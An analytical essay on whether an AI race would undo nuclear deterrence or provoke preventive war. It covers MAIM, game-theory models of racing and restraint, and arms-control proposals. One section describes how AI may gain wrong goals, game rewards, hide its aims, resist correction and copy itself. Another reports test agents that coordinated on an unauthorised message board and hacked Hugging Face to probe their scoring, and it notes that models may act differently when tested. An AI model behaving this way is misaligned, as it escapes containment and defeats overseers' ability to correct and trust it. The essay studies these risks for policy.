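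The danger depends partly on whether the rival can detect the threat in advance. Nobody can secretly launch tens of thousands of interceptors or fill an ocean with sensors, so Pimpale's projects would give the other side years of warning. It could respond by building more missiles and submarines, though he fears that each would cost the rival more than it would cost the leader to counter. But the rival might not be able to detect a sudden improvement in how AI analyses existing satellite images. That makes mobile launchers more vulnerable to surprise than submarines, because finding submarines also requires sensors that nobody has yet deployed.

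Even after an overnight breakthrough in AI, a president would have to trust the technology enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A mistake would mean a nuclear war, whose effects are well understood, while nobody knows how bad it would be to let a rival win the AI race.

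The steps states take to protect their deterrents from attack can also make accidents more likely. A driver who must move a launcher faster is more likely to crash it, and a government that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers decide when to fire. Horowitz (2026) argues that the more confidence states have in their second-strike capabilities, the less likely they are to use AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

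Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that winning the AI race would be disappointing whether or not deterrence survives. If it survives, the winner will not rule the world. If it doesn't, everyone is in danger, because threatened states will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate. This argument is slightly too simple, since a successful disarming strike would leave the winner dominant. But the winner would first have to get through a period in which its rivals could see their deterrents failing and still had weapons to use.

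### Gorillas guessing about humans

All these arguments rely on human judgement about what a superintelligence could do. In a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that a superintelligence would have the powers that people "have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall and colleagues add that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

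Fearon rejects this kind of reasoning. He compares it to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, no defence is possible, and the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own leaders with such power.

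That is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited powers, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would lack them. Fearon names some things no machine could do, such as travel faster than light, and admits that these limits are loose. A gorilla might correctly conclude that no human could beat it in a fight, but a hunter with a rifle could still kill it. So the objection weakens Fearon's flat prediction that AI will not undo the nuclear revolution.

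If humans can't judge what a superintelligence could do, Aschenbrenner can't know that it would find the submarines. The leader who has to order the strike can't judge this either, and would have only the machine's assurance that the plan will work. Deterrence requires only that this leader has serious doubts, so human ignorance helps deterrence as long as humans make the decision. If the superintelligence could talk the leader out of those doubts, or strike without asking, deterrence might fail, but the state that built it might no longer be in control.

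## Would a rival attack before the forecast came true?

A state that fears losing its nuclear deterrent or its independence to a rival's AI has a reason to attack while it still can, even if the forecast behind the fear is wrong. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop weapons programmes that, as inspectors later found, no longer existed.

### Why promises don't help

James Fearon, who thinks nuclear deterrence will survive AI, explained in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* how a shift in power can lead two rational, well-informed states to fight. Because war is destructive, some division of whatever is in dispute should leave both sides better off than fighting. But if one side is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use its greater strength later.

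Suppose two equally strong states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 40 from fighting now (50% of 100, minus 10), so both would do better with a permanent split of 55 to 45. But suppose both know that one of them will have a 90% chance of winning next year. The other could then expect nothing from a war (10% of 100, minus 10), so the stronger state could demand the whole territory and get it. The declining state therefore fights now for an expected 40 rather than accept 45 that it would not get to keep.

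The rising state can sometimes avoid such an attack by limiting its own growth or by giving its rival something it can't take back. Both are hard with superintelligence. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could do beforehand that would bind it once it had a decisive strategic advantage, because the usual international pressures would no longer work. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he mentions that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts the United States would accept such a strict limit, and China would also need a way to verify it.

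If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, the loser of the AI race would keep its independence, and the shift in power might be too small to justify a war. Leaders who disagree with him, however, would not be reassured by this argument.

### How strong must the belief be?

A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, shows how belief can lead to an attack. Attacking pays if

q × s × D > c

where q is the probability the attacker gives to the forecast that its rival will succeed, s is the chance that the attack works, D is the loss the attacker expects if the rival succeeds, and c is the cost of attacking, including any retaliation. D and c use the same scale, on which 1 means losing everything the state values.

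With s = 0.3, D = 0.5 and c = 0.1, q must exceed two-thirds for an attack. If c rises to 0.5, perhaps because the attack would probably start a major war, the rival will not attack at any value of q, since even q = 1 gives only 0.15 on the left-hand side. The condition does not depend on whether the forecast is true, so with the first set of numbers, leaders who are 80% sure of a false forecast will attack, while leaders who are only 30% sure of a true one will not.

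The condition also gives different answers for different kinds of attack. The values of s and c below are invented.

| Kind of attack | s | c | Belief needed if D = 0.5 | Belief needed if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 0.01 | 20% | 10% |
| Open cyberattack | 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% | 33% |
| Missile strike | 0.6 | 0.5 | No belief is enough | 83% |

Sabotage that risks little can be worthwhile for leaders who think the forecast is probably wrong. A missile strike makes sense only to leaders who are fairly sure the forecast is right and expect to lose everything if it is. Describing the prize as total domination rather than military superiority therefore matters, because it raises D, the loss leaders expect if the forecast comes true.

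The condition leaves out the value of waiting. Leaders have a reason to hold off if they can attack next year with better information. A forecast of very fast progress removes that reason, because next year may be too late.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They think the incentive to attack could keep the peace. A state that built superintelligence would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control of it, and would put everyone in danger if it didn't. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and all three writers think this would be fairly easy. Missiles can destroy a large data centre above ground. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total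 cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

No state could therefore expect to finish such a project undisturbed, so each should hold back. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which states hold back because rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance. They claim that it already describes the situation between the AI superpowers. They arrange the possible attacks on a ladder:

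1. Espionage against an AI company's messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights, spoiling its training or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including attacks on many data centres and threats against things unrelated to AI.

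"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states explain this escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends that they develop more ways to sabotage AI projects by hacking, so that they are less tempted to use missiles, and that they build large data centres far from cities. States would agree not to fortify these data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Inspections, possibly by AI systems that reveal only whether a site is following the rules, would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. According to the paper, the standoff is unlikely to last for decades but could give states time to build up such checks.

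Deterrence is the first of the strategy's three parts. The second, nonproliferation, aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips the way they track enriched uranium. Every sale would need a licence, and chips would be able to report which country they are in. AI companies would guard their model weights more closely and build in safeguards against misuse. Nonproliferation also supports deterrence, since MAIM works only if those who control many chips respond rationally to threats.

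The third part, competitiveness, covers the ordinary sources of national strength. It recommends that the United States make more chips at home, because it depends heavily on Taiwan, and admit more foreign AI scientists. It also calls for more drones, laws governing what AI agents may do, and measures to keep politics stable as machines take over jobs. This part fits less well with the first, because a rival may struggle to tell a large military AI programme from a bid for dominance.

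"Superintelligence Strategy" presents its plan as an alternative to three others. It argues that lifting all restrictions would arm terrorists, and that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger it. It also rejects the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed. It argues that a desert compound full of chips would be visible to satellites and easy to attack, and that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals.

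Despite the similar name, mutual assured destruction relies on states threatening to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. MAIM therefore depends on states being ready to carry out preventive attacks, and most of the criticism is about what happens if they try.

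### Can a rival see the project?

A state can't sabotage an AI project it doesn't know about, and because it has to judge a rival's models from a distance, it may sabotage a harmless project by mistake. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of frontier AI, points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. He adds that a model often gains abilities after training, when developers connect it to better tools.

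Abecassis also finds a circularity in the proposal. It tells states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they do not know when to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that a state might hide its work underground or spread it over many sites. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than the authors of MAIM acknowledge. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which deserves some credit for publishing it.)

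RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr worried more about attacks on the wrong target. In a March 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, they warned that poor intelligence might lead states to attack too early. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence service correctly identifies 90% of the real bids but also raises a false alarm about 10% of the other projects. Only about 32% of its alarms would be correct, so a leader who treated each alarm as proof would attack a harmless project about two times in three.

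Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but blame the race itself. Without MAIM, they argue, states would be just as badly informed and just as tempted to attack early, with no agreed escalation ladder or inspections to slow them down. They also think spying is easy for now, because security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax".

They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM. But if MAIM needs inspections to be safe, today's situation is not the stable default their paper describes, because there are no inspections. Spies who steal a company's messages may also learn what it is building but not how capable it will be. A foreign intelligence service is unlikely to do much better than METR, which could give only a wide range for how much progress had sped up, even though it was working inside Anthropic with the company's help.

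### Where is the line?

AI progress is more gradual than a nuclear attack, which is obvious when it happens. Wildeford and Delaney think a state could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that general progress in programming brings AI closer to automating its own research, so a state could approach the threshold for an attack without aiming for it. If that threshold is full automation of AI research, he thinks rivals might notice too late to respond.

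Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the line is clear enough. They say rivals should act when a huge fleet of AIs is designing the next generation without people, which *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an "intelligence recursion". They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time for sabotage. They also argue that deterrence does not require exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney's review gives a similar example. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and this uncertainty makes it more careful.

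These examples show that vague threats can work, but only against acts that everyone can see, such as causing a blackout or flying an aircraft across a border. But when AI does most of a company's research and people do the rest, a rival has to decide whether that counts as a recursion, and it may not learn how much of the research AI was doing until much later. METR found at Anthropic that AI can speed up progress well before it does all the research.

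Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. This would be easier to monitor and leave more time to respond, but it would also mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Companies already run very large data centres as ordinary businesses, so governments would have to agree to undo something they now encourage.

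### Would sabotage work?

The best-known sabotage of a weapons programme is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran. Abecassis notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can also recover from many attacks, because they track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either.

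Rehman and his colleagues made a deeper objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project because of a threat loses roughly what it would lose if the rival attacked, so it may as well continue. If sabotage has a 30% chance of succeeding, a state that keeps racing still has a 70% chance of the prize, but it has no chance if it stops. The threat deters only if sabotage is almost certain to work, if the project costs nearly as much as the prize is worth, or if the rival also threatens to destroy something else. Abecassis thinks states would end up making this last kind of threat. MAIM would then rely on punishment, which is more dangerous than denying a rival its goal.

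Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money protecting its project instead of improving its AI. If it kept fortifying its data centres and refusing to talk, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years.

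A delay may also be more useful to the attacker than the critics allow. If the leader is four months ahead, sabotage that delays it by six months puts it behind. In Delaney's review, an attack counts as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months, which is much easier than ending the programme. But the benefit lasts only until the leader rebuilds. If the attacker has not used the time to catch up or negotiate, it must decide again whether to attack, when the target is better protected and the rival is angrier.

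### Would the attacks stay limited?

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest problem. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might respond to a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A missile strike on a data centre would be a far greater provocation. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If so, the United States could deter the attacks on which MAIM depends, and MAIM would collapse.

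Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for superintelligence is so threatening that states could consider it an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They admit that few people see it this way yet, but think norms will change as the danger becomes clear, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also argue that an escalation ladder lets states begin with an early, limited attack, which warns the other side that it has crossed a line and gives it a chance to back down.

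Their point about early warnings conflicts with their claim that MAIM does not depend on anyone knowing who carried out an attack, since the risk of sabotage deters either way. *Superintelligence Strategy* even recommends some attacks because training is unpredictable and the victim may blame bad luck. But an attack that looks like a technical fault does not warn anybody. If the attacker wants to warn its rival, it has to reveal itself, and then the rival knows where to retaliate.

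Delaney has put numbers on the whole chain, taking the United States as the leader:

- 70% that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- 60% that China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- 60% that the United States will then back down instead of risking a world war.

He multiplies these to get about 25% for the outcome that MAIM predicts. The same numbers give about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI effectively and the United States does not back down. By his figures, effective sabotage would lead the United States to back down 60% of the time. His estimates are personal judgements, and he treats the United States as a single actor although private companies make many of the decisions.

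### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Most of this debate concerns a follower that attacks the leader before the leader succeeds. Two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, also considered an attack by the leader on a follower. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the factors that create pressure for preventive war and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and finds that war is unlikely overall, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

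The condition above suggests why. Before anyone has AGI, a leader who orders an attack is acting on a forecast. A state that already has AGI has seen what it can do, so it has less doubt about what a rival could do with the same technology, which raises q. If AI has also improved the state's weapons and cyber operations, an attack is more likely to work, which raises s, and may cost less, which would lower c.

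Hendrycks and Khoja do not address this study. They would probably answer that states should act during the recursion, before anyone has a monopoly to defend. But MAIM requires both sides to remain vulnerable, and a state that gets past the recursion may no longer be vulnerable. It could then use the same ladder against every follower with little fear of a response. Hendrycks and Khoja do worry about states that are far behind, and suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing the leader's models or disrupting its work.

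### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, argues in a chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on how soon AGI arrives, or on what it can do, than on what leaders expect. He does not assume that China would want to attack. Its leaders might be happy to let American companies reach AGI first, and then to steal the results and put them to use faster. They might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI owned by a private company.

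Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack. Each changes a different part of the condition.

| Approach | What a state might do | Effect on the condition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Harden or hide facilities, keep spare capacity, or destroy the attacker's weapons first | Lowers s | Most costs come at the start, and the attacker can choose the weakest point |
| Threaten and respond | Promise to retaliate | Raises c | Small or deniable attacks may go unpunished |
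| Reassure and reward | Share technology, allow inspections, or stay deliberately vulnerable | Lowers D | Promises can be broken, and suspicion fades slowly |

Threatening to destroy an attacker's data centres in return would often be too weak a deterrent, because a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept the loss of both sides' data centres. Mueller thinks the defender would have to threaten more than the attacker's AI industry, but then the attacker may doubt that the threat would be carried out. Reassurance also has limits, although he points to Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because it found its existing situation unbearable.

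The approaches can also conflict. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that a state leave its data centres vulnerable to reassure its rival, but it cannot do this and also make them as safe as possible. Mueller doubts that the United States could stay vulnerable on purpose, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and belongs to several private companies. He prefers measures that protect a state without threatening anyone, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify an attacker.

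Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop this into a strategy of making the American AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience seems the safest of these options, since it lowers s and does not require the two sides to trust each other. But it would also make the leader harder to stop, and a rival convinced it was about to lose everything might attack before the protection was complete.

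The easiest way to make an attack less likely might be to lower q. Mueller advises whichever country is ahead not to oversell the military power of AGI while its rival feels insecure. He admits that the US government has little influence over this, because AI companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment.

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter, thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer because both sides would know their relative positions. Her argument works only if what they learn is reassuring. If a faster race confirmed the forecast, it would reduce uncertainty by raising q, and the side behind would have less time to find a peaceful answer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, fears that a state would feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to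 fail.

People who believe the forecasts therefore face what the newsletter Import AI (2025) describes as a trap. Convincing governments that AI will transform the world may make war more likely, but keeping quiet would leave governments unprepared. Given the condition, one way to reduce this problem is to brief leaders on s and c as well as q. A leader told that a rival is about to gain permanent dominance has a reason to attack, but a much weaker one if also told that an attack would probably only delay the rival and might start a nuclear war.

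## Does the risk of losing control make racing irrational?

A state that wins the race to superintelligence may gain nothing if it can't control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues count this as the third danger of an AI race, after losing to a rival and starting a war. Earlier arms races carried the first two dangers, but loss of control is new, and it would harm the winner, the loser and every country that stayed out.

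In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use this danger to argue against racing, relying only on the racers' own assumptions. Advocates of a race expect superintelligence to overpower any army in the world. Katzke and Futerman reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence could then overpower the army of the state that built it.

### Why control might fail

Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for doing what they want. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. Developers may reward something slightly different from what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Or they may reward the right behaviour and still give the AI the wrong goal, because many goals lead to the same behaviour in training. The AI may then misbehave only in situations that the training did not cover.

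An AI with the wrong goal can be dangerous without being hostile. Power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a superintelligence would have reason to resist correction and to hide its aims until it could resist successfully. It might copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running.

Nobody knows how likely a loss of control is. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Katzke and Futerman take no position on the probability, but they argue that it is higher if the racers' assumptions are true. To give a state a decisive advantage, an AI would have to beat every other advanced AI of its time as well as existing armies. That is likely only if AI improves extremely fast, which would leave little time to find new ways of controlling each generation. A race also draws people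 and chips away from safety research. Someone who expects slower progress can worry less about control, but has less reason to expect a small lead to be decisive.

### When holding back becomes stable

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. Suppose two equally capable states can each race or hold back. On an invented scale, defeat is worth 0, victory is worth 100, and mutual restraint is worth 60 to each state. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

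| No risk of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | 0, 100 |
| A races | 100, 0 | 50, 50 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing. The same is true of B, so both race and get 50 when they could have had 60.

Now suppose any race has a 20% chance of ending in loss of control, in which case each state loses 200. A state that races alone then has an expected payoff of 40 (80% of 100, minus 20% of 200).

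| 20% risk of losing control | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60, 60 | −40, 40 |
| A races | 40, −40 | 0, 0 |

If B holds back, A now gets 60 by holding back and only 40 by racing, so neither state has a reason to break a mutual halt. But if B races, A still does better by racing too, because holding back doesn't protect it from B's mistakes. Katzke and Futerman call this kind of game a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, in which both states hold back or both race, so racing is irrational only for a state that is confident enough that its rival will hold back.

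With these payoffs, mutual restraint becomes stable when the risk passes about 13%. If losing control were no worse than being defeated, the risk would have to pass 40%. Under the original payoffs, even at a 20% risk, A should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. In Katzke and Futerman's example, A needs to be only 11% sure, because they make mutual cooperation worth five times as much as the best result from defecting. They say their argument holds even if states only slightly prefer mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would still be stable in that case, but the weaker the preference, the surer each state has to be that the other will hold back.

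A high enough risk of losing control can make racing irrational whatever the rival does. If two competing states, A and B, cut so many corners that the risk rises from 20% to over 36%, A does better to stay out even when B races.

Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might build superintelligence despite the danger. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, the United States would hold back only if a treaty cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%.

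Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a more detailed game in which one state may be ahead and nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible. They assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if states race. Both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, and both race if they don't, especially when they are nearly level. Under some conditions, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. States can sustain a mutual pause more easily when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, so confident forecasts may undermine one.

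Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because fear of AI is growing. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the game's outcome depends on what leaders in both countries believe, and a poll of Americans is weak evidence of what leaders in Beijing believe.

Safety research can make both states worse off in the simple game. Suppose it cuts the risk in the second table from 20% to 5%. Racing alone is then worth 85, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Both states race and get 37.5 each, less than the 60 each could have had by halting, which was stable at the higher risk. Rendall and colleagues still want states to share safety research, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.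 Sharing makes sense if the states would have raced anyway, because the research then raises each state's payoff from 0 to 37.5.

### Careful and careless builders

The best argument for racing is that someone less careful may otherwise build superhuman AI first. Rendall and colleagues partly agree, because AI is quicker to build without safety precautions, which gives careless developers an advantage. Even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one went ahead.

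Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build up a lead and then use part of it to work on safety during the intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan works only if China does not attack first and later either accepts American terms or is disarmed with tolerable losses. The US government must also want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

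A careful state can make the world safer by racing, but only if it stays careful. Suppose a careless rival has a 20% chance of losing control if it races alone and a 30% chance if it wins against competition. If a careful state joins the race, with a 70% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing control if it wins, the overall risk falls to 16% (70% × 10% + 30% × 30%). But if competition raises the careful state's own risk to 20%, the overall risk is 23%, which is higher than if it had stayed out.

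Miles Brundage's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to expect the worse result. In 2025 the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if others did. Companies had sometimes held models back for many months in the past, but by then outside testing took between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that some of the testing had become faster with practice, but he argues that if this were the whole explanation, companies would also be fixing more known faults before release, and they aren't. His evidence is about companies, and a government might feel less pressure if it had a long lead and knew it.

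### Is a short race safer than a long one?

Sarah Kreps argues for a fast, open race because she thinks it would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She compares that period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to reduce uncertainty, because governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might unfold and how the other side would interpret them. Rivals whose simulations gave similar results would be less likely to misread each other.

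Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so there is a long and dangerous period to shorten. She also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. She admits that this openness is fragile, since a state that discloses its work while its rival hides may fall behind. Her discussion of the AI's own failures is mostly about hallucinations, or false outputs, and leaves out the possibility that an AI understands its orders but doesn't follow them. She says hallucinations are becoming less frequent and that armed forces can prepare for them.

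Brundage worries about this kind of AI, arguing that it is getting easier to build systems that know what people want but harder to make sure that they care. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right about the timing, hardly any of the ambiguous period is left to shorten, and moving faster would only leave less time for safety work.

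The two therefore disagree partly about when AGI will come. Kreps's range includes the expert panel's median of 2050, while Brundage's forecast is closer to the AI Futures Project's. His record so far suggests his forecast may be too early. He thought AI would probably be superhuman at almost all coding and maths by the end of 2025, but Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% time horizon of only about 12 hours.

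Even if Kreps's dates are right, her argument depends more on openness than on speed, and a race gives states and companies reasons to hide what they are doing. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report suggest that commercial competition already leads companies to hide their work. If so, governments that expect the winner to dominate are unlikely to be more open.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on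 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The attack had ended a week earlier, and Hugging Face had disclosed it on 16 July.

Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident also shows that a leading developer can fail to contain its agents and not realise it for days, which should worry a government that plans to race and rely on its developers to keep control.

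The attack is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked, which is very different from seeking power over people. OpenAI could also act to contain the agents once it knew what they had done. Nobody can derive the 20% in the table, or any other figure for permanent loss of control, from one such incident.

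The incident could be mildly reassuring, since it suggests that dangerous behaviour may appear while people can still correct it. But Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes behave differently when they can. If OpenAI's later models behave well in tests, that will be limited evidence that the company has solved the problem.

### Would a rival believe a promise?

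In a trust dilemma, each state needs a reason to believe that the other will hold back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) draw on international relations research about how states make promises believable. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use any decisive strategic advantage it gained from superintelligence to threaten their survival as independent states. They call such a threat "trampling".

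One answer is a costly signal, an action that informs others because it requires a sacrifice. For example, a government can mobilise troops to show that it is willing to make sacrifices to get its way. A government can also tie its hands by making a promise that it would suffer for breaking. It usually does this in public, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation.

Such signals are hard to believe, like any rising state's promises, because an aggressive state could pretend to be restrained until it had the power to do as it liked. Even a sincere promise may not last, because new leaders take office and existing ones may grow more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They think that if everyone were certain the United States was about to gain such dominance alone, credible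 restraint might require technical breakthroughs as well as a large policy effort.

Real rivals are less certain, which makes the task easier. China's leaders may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use it against them. If they gave each of these a 50% chance, they would see a 12.5% chance of all three happening. Measures that lowered the chance they gave to the third from 50% to 20% would lower the total to 5%. In the earlier invented example of preventive attacks, covert sabotage became worthwhile at 10% for leaders who expected to lose everything, so a modest gain in trust could be enough to prevent it.

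This kind of restraint reduces the risk of war but not the risk of losing control. Even if China's leaders believed every American promise, an American superintelligence that escaped could still destroy their country. Reassurance might even encourage the United States to race, because being ahead would be less dangerous. To reduce the risk of losing control, states would have to show that they are not building superintelligence, or at least that they will not build it until they can control it.

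### Telling a bid for superintelligence from a business

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could check this. They think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the ordinary economy. Inspections of other technologies have worked under those conditions.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are far more pessimistic about arms control for AI in general. They place AI in a "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to catch a country cheating would probably also see military and commercial secrets, whereas nuclear inspectors can visit a power station without learning much about a country's conventional forces.

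Vaynman and Volpe's description fits the present AI industry better. Companies such as Anthropic use the same family of models to speed up their own research and to serve customers, so a rival can't easily tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary business. Brundage thinks chips offer a partial solution, since few companies make advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. But he admits that knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal who controls them or what they are computing, and that better algorithms can get more out of the same chips.

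Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and AI companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put cryptographic marks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to produce explanations that people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow its rules to obtain advanced military AI. Companies would have commercial reasons to join. American chemical firms, for example, took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention after facing losses of up to $600 million a year if shut out of regulated markets.

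Such a cartel could make future arms control easier, but it would not limit how capable civilian AI becomes, and superintelligence may well come from a civilian company. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that if the dominance forecast were right, and the first state to reach AGI could use it to eliminate its adversaries, the temptation to cheat might be too strong for any state to agree to a cartel. Leaders convinced by the case for racing therefore have the least reason to join.

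### Amodei's call to slow down

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would host evaluators too, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

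Others were less keen. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). President Trump rejected new guardrails, and Rendall and colleagues quote his view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

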